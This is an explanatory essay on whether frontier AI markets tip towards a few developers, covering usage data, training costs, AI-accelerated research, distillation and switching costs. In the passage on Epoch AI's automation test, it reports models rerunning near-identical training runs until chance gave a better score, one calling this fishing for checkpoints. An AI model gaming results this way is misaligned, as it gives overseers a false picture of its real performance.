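The Cliqz and Bing results are compatible because the two search engines had very different amounts of data. Cliqz had too little to answer most searches well. Bing had served a tenth of the American desktop market for years, and had enough that more data brought smaller improvements. A lack of data can thus keep a newcomer from becoming good enough for users to take seriously, even if extra data does little to help the leader pull away from an established second. For frontier AI, this would suggest a market with a few strong developers that is hard for others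 to enter, which is closer to the oligopoly the OECD worries about than to a single winner.

### What AI developers can learn from use

The most obvious usage data for an AI developer are ratings, which users give by clicking a thumbs-up or picking the better of two answers. The developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. Ratings cost little to collect, but most users never give any, and those who do may rate an answer highly because it flatters them.

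Users' edits are more informative. If a lawyer asks for a contract clause and rewrites half of it, the developer has both a flawed answer and a corrected one, and can train the model to imitate the correction. Even without edits, requests that users repeat or abandon show where the model fails and what the developer should work on next.

Coding agents leave the richest records. A session can include the programmer's request, each change the agent made, the test results and whether the programmer kept the code. The AI developer can turn this record into a practice task by restoring the program to its earlier state, letting a new model try the job many times, and rewarding the attempts that pass the tests. Records of other completed work could be used similarly. An insurer's file on a claim, from the first letter to the payment, shows what a finished job looks like, although no automatic test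 can confirm that the insurer handled the claim well.

The lesson about rare queries in search may not apply to language models. A search engine relies on what people clicked after the same or a similar query, whereas a language model has learned from a vast body of text and can often handle a request that nobody has made before. But public text records little of some skilled work, such as how an experienced accountant closes a company's books. A developer with many professional users may see thousands of examples of such work that its rivals can't find elsewhere.

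Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, expected the feedback loop from usage data to be strong for general models that serve the public, moderate for models that serve one industry, and weak for models adapted to one person, because fine-tuning for one user does little for another. Even for general models, they expected the ten-millionth user to contribute less than the first. Leaders would improve faster at first, but smaller developers could later reach similar quality. A leader that stayed dominant after that would not necessarily have the better model.

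This argument is based on theory rather than measurements. The cleanest test would resemble the Cliqz experiment: a developer would train several copies of one model on different amounts of usage data and compare them on the same tasks. Outsiders can't do this for a frontier model, because the developer holds both the logs and the model. A company's announcement that its coding tool improved after training on live sessions is weaker evidence. It may show that usage data help, but a competition authority needs to know how much worse the tool would be with a quarter of the sessions.

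### Limits on the use of the data

Developers can't train on all the usage data they collect. Consumer assistants commonly let people opt out of training on their conversations, and contracts with businesses generally bar training on the customer's data unless the customer agrees. These contracts matter most for agents, because businesses hold many of the records of completed work that would be most useful for training them.

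Such limits slow the loop, but they don't necessarily help a smaller rival. Suppose a leader has 4 million usable sessions and its rival has 1 million, and new privacy rules remove three-quarters of each firm's sessions. The leader still has four times as much data, so it still makes 13 or 50 percent fewer errors, depending on which of the earlier curves applies. The gap in error rates, measured in percentage points, widens because both firms are now on a steeper part of the curve.

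Data from other sources narrow the gap. Developers pay experts to write and grade answers, and they generate synthetic data (artificial examples, often from another model). If both firms in the example add 6 million equally useful records, the leader has 10 million and the rival has 7 million. If a is 0.1, the leader now makes only 3.5 percent fewer errors than the rival. If a is 0.5, it makes 16 percent fewer, down from 50 percent. However, the rival must pay for some records that the leader gets for free, and bought or synthetic examples may miss what real users ask for.

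Coding illustrates how far developers might be able to replace usage data with other training data. Without any customers, a developer can take public programs, break them on purpose and train a model to repair them, using tests to check the repairs. A lead in usage should therefore matter less for tasks a machine can check than for tasks only the customer can judge, such as writing a sales letter or a lesson plan.

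### Whether data are a barrier to entry

Competition authorities began to worry about data early in the generative AI boom. The US Federal Trade Commission warned that large technology firms control key inputs, including large stores of training data, and might use them to entrench their position unlawfully. Jonathan Kanter, then head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said feedback effects could let dominant firms control the new markets. Andreas Mundt, who leads the German competition authority, described AI as a "first-class fire accelerator" for conduct that harms competition.

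ICLE, which collected these statements in comments to the Justice Department in 2024, thinks the fear is misplaced. It argues that if data were decisive, Google and Meta should have won, because Meta had perhaps the world's largest collection of real chats and Google had been working on AI for a decade. But the first big success came from OpenAI, which had no comparable store of user data. In April 2023, ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors, while Google's Bard had 19.5 million.

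This is good evidence against the idea that data from search or social media would let these firms take over the market for AI assistants, at least in the early years. It is much weaker evidence against a feedback loop within that market, in which usage data could sustain a lead that began for other reasons. Once ChatGPT was ahead, OpenAI had more chatbot conversations to learn from than anyone else, and those are the most relevant data for improving a chatbot.

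ICLE also objects to calling data a "barrier" to entry. Firms use data to make better or cheaper products, so the term comes close to treating competition itself as a barrier. This objection is persuasive when the leader's users share in the benefits, but less so in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model after the market has tipped, because the winner no longer improves its product and its data serve only to deter the rival.

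ICLE made a stronger argument in 2024 when it complained that the theory had little empirical support. It noted that an influential report for the British government had cited only two empirical studies on the strength of data advantages, and that they contradicted each other. Klein and colleagues' experiment and Allcott and colleagues' estimates have since provided some of the missing evidence on search, and there is support in it for both sides.

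The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues more broadly that developers can get data elsewhere. They can collect public text from the web, license collections, buy from data brokers or make synthetic data. The kind of data can also matter more than the amount. A facial recognition system for a diverse city will work better if trained on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces from one group. The Mercatus Center concedes that too much synthetic data can make models worse, a problem known as model collapse.

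Its main evidence is that competitors have been able to enter the market. GPT-4 had a commanding technical lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that surpassed it. OpenAI's lead in usage didn't stop others from matching GPT-4 within about a year. But that lead may have helped OpenAI move ahead again in the meantime, so counting the laboratories that have passed GPT-4 can't show whether the gap between them and the leader is growing. The leader can also use most of the sources that the Mercatus Center lists and combine them with its own usage data.

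Comparing business and consumer customers gives stronger evidence. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among American businesses while ChatGPT led with consumers, which suggests that conversations with the general public are not enough to make the best model for every purpose. The feedback loop between usage data and model quality could still operate separately in each segment, for example if Anthropic's business customers supplied it with more of the data that matter for business tasks. Contracts that bar training on customer data would weaken that explanation.

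More users also bring in more money. Schrepel and Pentland expected large developers to pay for exclusive databases that small ones couldn't afford, and to spend more on advertising and training. This advantage would remain even if no developer trained models on customers' conversations.

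## Whether spending and automated research widen a lead

A developer with more customers can buy more computing power, train a better model with it and win still more customers. The better model can also speed up the developer's own research, so the next model arrives sooner. Neither loop depends on network effects or usage data.

### Spreading the cost of training

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the costs of a model into three parts. Pre-training, which creates the general model, is a large fixed cost that the developer pays before the first sale. Fine-tuning adds a smaller fixed cost for each job the model is adapted to. Inference adds a cost for every request. Pre-training costs the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million, so the firm with the most sales has the lowest cost per sale.

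Korinek and Vipra also expect very large economies of scope, meaning savings from selling several products together, because one model can check computer code, edit letters and plan holidays. A firm that sold only holiday planning would have to recover the full cost of pre-training from its travel customers, or rent a model from a company that serves many kinds of customers.

If a developer spends $5 billion on training a model and sells 20 billion units of output, each a million tokens, training adds $0.25 to the cost of each unit. For a rival that spends as much on training but sells a quarter as many units, it adds $1.00. The $0.75 gap stays the same whatever inference costs, but it matters less as inference gets more expensive.

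| Inference cost per unit | Larger firm's total | Smaller firm's total | Smaller firm's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0.50 | $1.25 | 150% |
| $1.00 | $1.25 | $2.00 | 60% |
| $5.00 | $5.25 | $6.00 | 14% |
| $20.00 | $20.25 | $21.00 | 4% |

At $20 a unit, the smaller firm could make up the difference by running its chips slightly more efficiently, but at 25 cents it has almost no chance of competing on price. The Autorité de la concurrence says inference costs are well above training costs, which weakens the argument from scale but doesn't refute it. In the second row, the larger firm spends four times as much on inference as on training, and its rival's costs are still 60 percent higher.

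The smaller firm could also spend only $1.25 billion on training, which would give it the same cost per unit as the leader but a worse model. How much worse depends on how fast the leader's computing power grows. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power behind frontier models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year over 15 years. At that rate, a firm that can always afford a quarter of the leader's computing power has roughly what the leader used a year earlier, so it stays about a year behind on this measure.

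### Why a growing market may not make room

Market growth usually lets more firms enter an industry with high fixed costs. If the market in the example grew tenfold and training still cost $5 billion, the smaller firm would have to add only 10 cents to each unit, and the gap would shrink to 7.5 cents.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why some industries stay concentrated as their markets grow. Where customers respond to quality, and firms can raise quality by spending on research beforehand, a bigger market makes it worthwhile to spend more. This spending is a sunk cost, meaning a firm can't recover it by leaving the market. Suppose the leader responds to the tenfold growth with a $50 billion training run. A rival that matches this spending must once again add $1.00 to each unit to cover it, so the market is ten times larger but has no room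 for another firm of that size.

Sutton's argument explains why a few firms may continue to hold most of a growing market. It doesn't imply that only one firm will remain, or that the same firms will keep leading. The argument depends on customers continuing to pay for improvements. If most of them decide a cheaper model is good enough, a firm can stay profitable without a frontier model.

Spending on frontier models has risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra was $130 million in 2023. They also cite a growth rate of about 3.1 times a year for such spending. If that rate had continued, a comparable model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run and leave out earlier failed attempts and trial runs. Growth must eventually slow, because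 no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

Korinek and Vipra concluded that the rising cost of a frontier model was quickly reducing the number of developers a market of a given size could support, which pushed the industry towards natural monopoly. But the market was also growing, and they could not tell whether it would grow faster than the cost.

Revenue has since grown very quickly. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. If training costs kept rising at about three times a year, the market could now support more frontier developers than before. That assumption is very uncertain because the growth rate for costs comes from earlier years. Companies also spend much of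 the new revenue on inference, so it isn't available for training.

### Who can pay for the next model

Todd found that OpenAI's revenue was growing three to four times a year, while Anthropic's, which started from a smaller base, was growing about ten times. If revenue mattered most, OpenAI should have pulled away, because it started with higher sales.

A developer can catch up without funding its next model from sales of the last one, because investors will pay if they expect large profits later. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and by August 2024 it had released a model that ranked third among developers in a popular comparison. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the frontier was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough.

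A developer can also fund AI with revenue from its other businesses. Alphabet, Google's owner, told investors in February 2026 that it expected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, which its advertising business helps to cover. Anthropic has no such business and raised $30 billion from investors in the same month. A loop that starts with AI revenue therefore describes Google poorly, because Google could afford to lose money on AI for years.

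A developer can also use its access to investors to hold rivals back. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it insisted that investors agree not to fund its competitors, according to Korinek and Vipra. They compare the industry with the early online platforms, many of which lost money for years until the losses became unsustainable and only one or a few firms survived. The same could happen in AI if investors lost patience. A developer whose revenue covered its next training run could continue, while an equally good one that relied on investors might have to stop. The revenue loop would then matter much more than it has so far.

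### When AI speeds up its maker's research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model makes the fastest progress on the next one. They think this could let a leader draw further and further ahead if progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

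A simple model shows what that condition involves. Let A be a developer's capability, and let it grow at a rate proportional to A to the power p:

dA/dt = A^p

Two developers follow this equation, and one starts 20 percent ahead. Neither learns anything from the other.

| p | Lead at the start | After 1 unit of time | After 1.5 units | After 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
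| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 47% | 136% | – |

The leader's advantage fades on its own when p is below 1 and grows at an accelerating rate when p is above 1. The last cell is empty because at p = 1.5 the leader's capability becomes infinite after about 1.8 units of time. Real capability cannot become infinite, so the equation can describe only the period before some limit, such as a shortage of chips, slows growth.

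The follower's delay is constant in all three cases. Depending on p, the follower reaches each capability level 0.17 to 0.19 units of time after the leader. But at p = 1.5, the leader gains far more capability during that delay than it did at the start. A statement that one developer is "six months behind" another therefore can't show whether the lead is widening. An observer also needs to know how much capability the leader now gains in six months.

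### What p stands for

The exponent p combines how much AI helps researchers with how much harder improvements become to find. Suppose that when a model becomes 1 percent more capable, researchers become h percent more productive, but the next 1 percent gain becomes g percent harder to find.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple assumption that labour and experiments matter about equally. Doubling the labour alone then raises research output by only 41 percent. With the computing power for experiments held fixed, this gives:

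p = 1 + h/2 − g

If h and g are both 1, p is 0.5 and the lead shrinks. If h is 2 and g is 0.5, p is 1.5 and the lead grows. A leader that spends its extra revenue on more chips for experiments can raise the exponent, so the spending and research loops can reinforce each other.

Nobody has measured p well, partly because capability has no natural unit. If a model's capability doubles every year, p is 1, but measuring the same progress in doublings gives a rise of one point a year and a p of 0. Scores on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, have the same problem, since ten points near the top may be much harder to gain than ten in the middle.

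Developers also add staff and chips while their models improve, so progress would speed up somewhat even if the models were no help. Asking employees how much AI helps them is not a reliable way to separate the models' contribution from that of the added staff and chips. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's survey of its staff and found it weak evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

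Even accurate answers could mislead, because people tend to think of the part of their work that AI does best. Imagine a research project that takes ten weeks, six for writing code and four for choosing ideas and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the project takes four and a half weeks, 2.2 times faster overall. If coding took no time at all, the project would still need four weeks. The loop would then stop accelerating until AI could also shorten those four weeks.

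### Evidence that research has sped up

The most detailed evidence comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

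Lorica reports that the estimate of "twice" ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also involves tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to train for.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. The remaining evidence depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

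Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, calculated what a doubling would require. Capability depends on chips as well as methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. She put today's figure at perhaps ten times, allowing for faster research also using up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times. The match is encouraging, but Cotra's figure is a rough calculation and the staff's is the kind of self-report that METR had criticised in May.

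The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew the boldest conclusions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

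They estimated this date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in the models' research judgement gave the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave the middle of 2028. The versions of the group's full model that fitted the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027. If AI's contribution keeps growing as these forecasts imply, p is above 1 for the time being.

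The group's record is a reason to be cautious about the dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed their forecasts. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. They were right to change their minds when new evidence arrived, but most of it came from one report on one company, and a model that missed the speed-up by so much is weak evidence of how it will continue.

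METR examined only Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google may have sped up by the same amount. A competition authority therefore can't tell from Anthropic's acceleration alone whether the company's lead is growing.

### Evidence that people are still needed

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could do a whole research project alone. Their organisation, Epoch AI, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new training technique. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a technique that humans had recently published and neither model had seen.

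GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the gain from the human technique on a generous reading, and 15 percent once Owen and Bye accounted for the extra time its method took. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would therefore have to check all the work, which reduces the benefit of having AI do it.

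The human technique was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of it. Fable 5.1 attempted the same but gave up after several failed experiments. The models evidently had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

Other Epoch AI tests used the organisation's own everyday tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two best models scored 65 percent on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the two newer ones named in the title, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

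These results are compatible with METR's because Epoch AI tested what models can do without people, while METR looked at how fast people and models progress together. A model that can't run a project may still save its users weeks of coding. The distinction matters for p because, as long as people have to choose the ideas and check the results, their time limits how fast the loop can run. Epoch AI's invention test also used a single task, and models are changing quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

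### What developers say about their own lead

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later generations. A company raising money has good reason to say this, because it makes investing now look like the last chance to own a share of a winning company.

The claim is about what happens after 2026, so nobody can fully test it yet. So far, no single developer has pulled far ahead of the others. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index when Hong tested them.

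Anthropic has been more cautious about its current speed. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR similarly judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

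Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in the documents for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic has mixed motives for saying this, because investors may like the news, but the threshold is part of a safety policy and crossing it invites calls to slow down.

### How knowledge reaches rivals

The equation for A leaves out anything a follower learns from the leader. In practice followers learn a great deal, which is why 16 laboratories could surpass GPT-4 within about 20 months of its release.

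Published research used to be the easiest way for developers to learn from one another. Korinek and Vipra write that most laboratories shared their findings about model design quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after which competition ended the practice. Anthropic evidently believes that a few pages of text would help its rivals. It explained its cuts to METR's assessment by saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

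Secrets also spread when people who know them leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI. But the leaders have an advantage in keeping such people, because newcomers usually have to pay a premium to hire them and researchers like to work where there is plenty of computing power. Hiring can also concentrate the industry. In March 2024, Microsoft took on most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in a deal that included a $650 million licence.

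A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. The rival has already paid for the trial and error behind those answers, so the follower gets part of the benefit at a small fraction of the cost. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Developers try to prevent distillation by forbidding it in their terms of service, closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' intermediate reasoning. The surest defence is not to sell the best model, but that means giving up the revenue from it.

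A newcomer that starts from an open-weight model avoids the cost of pre-training, so in the earlier example it wouldn't have to recover the $5 billion. Followers also have reasons to give models away. Meta entered late with a model that was clearly behind the frontier, and Korinek and Vipra argue that releasing it openly was the only way for the company to matter. Meta earns its money from advertising, so the free model didn't undercut its main business. This competition lasts only as long as someone is willing to give away a model that may have cost billions.

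Better algorithms reduce the cost of matching an older model. If the computing cost of a given capability halves every year, matching a model that costs $5 billion today will cost $1.25 billion in two years. But the leader can use the same algorithms, so followers may reach the old frontier more cheaply without getting any closer to the new one. A method that the leader keeps secret widens the lead. If it makes training three times as efficient, it is worth as much as having three times the chips.

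Theft is another possibility. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself.

To add all these channels to the equation, suppose the follower makes its own progress and also closes a certain fraction of the gap in each unit of time by learning from the leader. If p is 1 or less, any learning shrinks the leader's percentage advantage. If p is 1.5, the follower must close the gap at a rate of about 48 percent per unit of time to keep the lead at 20 percent. Once both firms are four times as capable, the required rate is about 95 percent. Leaks that keep the lead from widening today may therefore not be enough later, unless AI also makes copying faster.

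### How far followers lag

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The estimate covers only released models and predates most of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the frontier now moves twice as fast, a developer that is still three months behind is missing as much progress as six months used to bring.

The gap also depends on who has access to the best research tools. A rival might start half a year behind, measured at the old pace of progress. If AI doubles only the leader's pace, the gap after a year is one and a half years of progress at the old pace. If the rival can rent equally good tools, both firms double their pace and the gap stays at half a year of old progress, which the rival can now cover in three months. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding tools to other software companies, so a rival's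 prospects depend partly on how much better the two firms' unreleased models are than the ones it can rent.

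## Switching costs, developer tools and default placement

A rival that matches the leader's quality still has to persuade the leader's customers to switch. They may refuse because of what they would lose, or never consider switching because the leader's product is already on their phones.

### Bargains first, high prices later

Klemperer's work on switching costs predicts that firms will offer bargains to win customers and raise prices once those customers find it hard to leave. Suppose any supplier can serve a customer for $100 a year, and changing supplier costs the customer $30. In the second year, a supplier can charge its existing customers $130, because switching to a rival that charges $100 would also cost them $130 in total. Suppliers foresee this and compete for new customers in the first year by cutting their price to $70. The customer pays $200 over the two years, the same as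 if switching were free.

A better rival that arrives in the second year and can serve customers for $80 would still have to charge less than $70 to win one from an incumbent willing to sell at cost. It would lose money at that price, so the incumbent can charge existing customers $110 and keep them all. The newcomer has to rely on people who haven't chosen a supplier yet.

AI suppliers may still be keeping prices low to attract customers they can charge more later. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets simple per-token pricing as a sign that suppliers are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. However, competition and cheaper inference also push prices down, so low prices don't show that suppliers plan to raise them later. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that most closed models kept their launch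 price for as long as they were on sale, and that new versions often cost about the same as the ones they replaced. List prices up to December 2025 therefore showed no general move to exploit existing customers. Suppliers could still do so in other ways, such as tightening usage limits or charging large companies more when they renew their contracts.

Switching costs don't tip a market by themselves. Network effects make the leader more attractive to new customers, while switching costs only keep existing customers with their current supplier, whether or not it is the leader. If switching costs keep half of all companies with OpenAI and the other half with Anthropic, the market is locked in but hasn't tipped. The danger is that switching costs make an otherwise temporary lead permanent.

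### What consumers would lose

A person who switches assistants loses their past conversations and anything the old assistant had stored about them. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), its opinion on AI agents, also mentions "project" spaces, which hold standing instructions so that users don't have to repeat them. A teacher who switches after a year of planning lessons with one assistant would have to explain the class, the syllabus and the preferred format again. An agent that sorts email and manages a calendar is even harder to replace, because the user must also reconnect each account and decide what the new agent may do with it.

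Some suppliers help new users transfer what their old assistant knows about them. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, and they then copy its answer into Claude. Google began offering something similar for Gemini in France soon afterwards.

The Autorité sees several weaknesses in these tools. A supplier could block them by instructing its assistant to refuse such requests. They also suit a single, complete move better than regular use of two assistants, whose memories soon diverge again. Still, they probably remove much of the difficulty of switching for people who use an assistant casually and have little stored in it.

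Habit may do more than stored data to keep people from switching chatbots. Most chatbots have a free version, but many people may stay with their first one because they haven't tried another recently. Similarly, some Google users came to like Bing only after Allcott and colleagues paid them to try it.

### What businesses would have to rebuild

When an insurer uses a model to read claims, its engineers have usually written long prompts and adjusted them until the model stopped making certain mistakes. They have also collected a few thousand old claims to test it on, and perhaps fine-tuned it on the company's files. A new model may misread prompts that worked well with the old one, so the engineers would have to repeat the tests and much of the tuning.

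Switching models involves more than changing software. Companies told the Autorité that security approvals, data-handling rules and multi-year contracts all make it harder to change supplier. Staff need retraining, and output may drop for a while. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, includes migration costs and past testing among the reasons a model can be available from many hosts and still attract little use.

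A business depends most on a supplier when it uses a model through the supplier's API, because the supplier then controls the model's updates, reliability and price. On June 12, 2026, the American government restricted foreign users' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, but they had given every foreign company that relied on these models a reason to keep a second supplier ready. Downloading an open-weight model avoids the risk of losing access, though the Autorité warns that the model may not stay competitive in the long run.

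### Know-how that fits one model family

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how experience alone can tie a business to a supplier. In the November 2026 revision, a company builds an application on the only model available. The more people use the application, the more the company learns about the model's strengths and failures, which makes the same family of models cheaper to adapt next time. When a rival model arrives, none of this experience applies to it.

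The first developer also chooses how open to be, for example by publishing documentation, tools or the model's parameters. Openness makes its model easier to adapt, but the company can reuse some of the published material to adapt the rival's model. When both developers charge the same in the second period, the company stays with the first if

kQ₁ ≥ η

where Q₁ is how much people used the application in the first period, k is how quickly use turns into know-how, and η is how open the first developer was. The developer can keep the company by publishing less, which lowers η, or by charging less, which raises use.

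The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to one of their numerical examples. The highest possible openness is 1.5, and the developer can charge either 2.5 or 0.5 per unit of use.

| Speed of learning (k) | Name of the strategy | First-period fee | Openness (η) | Supplier in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | First developer |
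| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | First developer |

When the company learns slowly, keeping it would cost too much, so the developer charges the high fee and lets it go. When the company learns a little faster, the developer keeps it by withholding material that would help the rival. When it learns faster still, a low fee builds up so much experience that the developer can be fairly open and still keep it. A cheap model with good documentation can therefore create strong lock-in, which an authority would miss if it looked only for high prices and secrecy.

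Forcing the developer to be open can backfire in this model. At k = 0.25, the developer could not keep the company under full openness, so it would charge the high fee instead of the low one while it could. The company would put 39 percent less work into its application in the first period and 9 percent more in the second. Xu and colleagues find that the early loss can outweigh the later gain, but that this problem can disappear if the company's experience also helps with the rival's model.

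Unlike in Klemperer's pattern, the price never rises in the second period, because the developer has to match a cheap rival. Two other assumptions make lock-in easier than it may be in practice. The models are equally capable, so the rival can't win by being much better, and the company doesn't consider how today's choices will affect tomorrow's costs. A company that looked ahead would try to keep its tests and tools independent of any one model. How far it could do so is an empirical question, and Xu and colleagues don't estimate k from data.

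### What makes it easier to move

Routing services remove much of the technical work of switching AI suppliers. A programmer who uses OpenRouter, the largest of them, can send requests to hundreds of models through one interface and name a backup in case the first choice fails. OpenRouter charges a 5.5 percent fee when customers buy credit, which is small relative to the benefit of being able to leave a supplier quickly.

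The large cloud companies run marketplaces with many models, but none offers every model. According to the Autorité, in June 2026 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon and Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-5, and only Google offered Gemini 3. An Amazon customer could therefore replace GPT-5 with Claude without leaving Amazon's platform, but would need to go to Google for Gemini.

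Open protocols make it easier to switch models without rebuilding the tools around them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, is a shared format for connecting agents to outside data and software. An insurer that connects its claims database through MCP can later connect a different agent in the same way. This compatibility weakens any indirect network effect from tools.

One company told the Autorité that MCP changes often, that remote connections can be unstable, and that nobody has fully solved how to pass permissions from a user to an agent. Many others feared that a dominant firm could take control of a standard like MCP and write the rules in its own favour.

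A shared interface also doesn't remove the need to test whether a new model does the job. The insurer could send its first claim to a rival model within minutes, but it would need to check the model's answers on thousands of claims before relying on them. Coding agents may soon do part of this work, such as rewriting prompts and rerunning tests, which would make switching cheaper for customers of every supplier.

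### How much customers move in practice

Demirer and colleagues found that, among firms renting models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. In June 2025, most of the firms using more than one model still sent over 90 percent of their use to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret their use of other models as experimentation.

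These figures are a poor measure of switching between developers. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a firm with two OpenAI models counted as multi-homing. A firm that used GPT on Azure and Claude on Amazon appeared to use only one model. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

OpenRouter's data cover many developers, but its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most. In an early analysis, *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that they adopted new models quickly, with use levelling off within weeks, and that applications commonly used several models. However, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which has data up to April 2026, found that only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more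 models in the latest month. Since changing models on OpenRouter takes little technical work, many of the applications that used only one probably do a single job which that model handles well.

The same data show that popular models come and go much faster than the companies behind them:

| Weeks later | Share of the top ten models still in the top ten | Share of the top ten developers still in the top ten |
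|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 92% |
| 8 | 50% | 87% |
| 12 | 35% | 80% |

The ranking is based on customers' spending. The difference arises partly because customers replace a model with its successor from the same developer. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models took most of their demand from older Sonnet models and little from other developers' models. Rapid turnover among models is therefore weak evidence that developers' positions are contestable. Changes in which developer leads are better evidence, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

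Some customers keep using the same model for months. *State of AI* (2026), by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which both have a commercial interest in the market, tracked groups of users month by month. Users in most groups soon left, but about 40 percent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using the same model in the fifth month. The study attributes this to a "glass slipper" effect, in which a model is the first to solve a customer's problem and the customer then builds everything around it.

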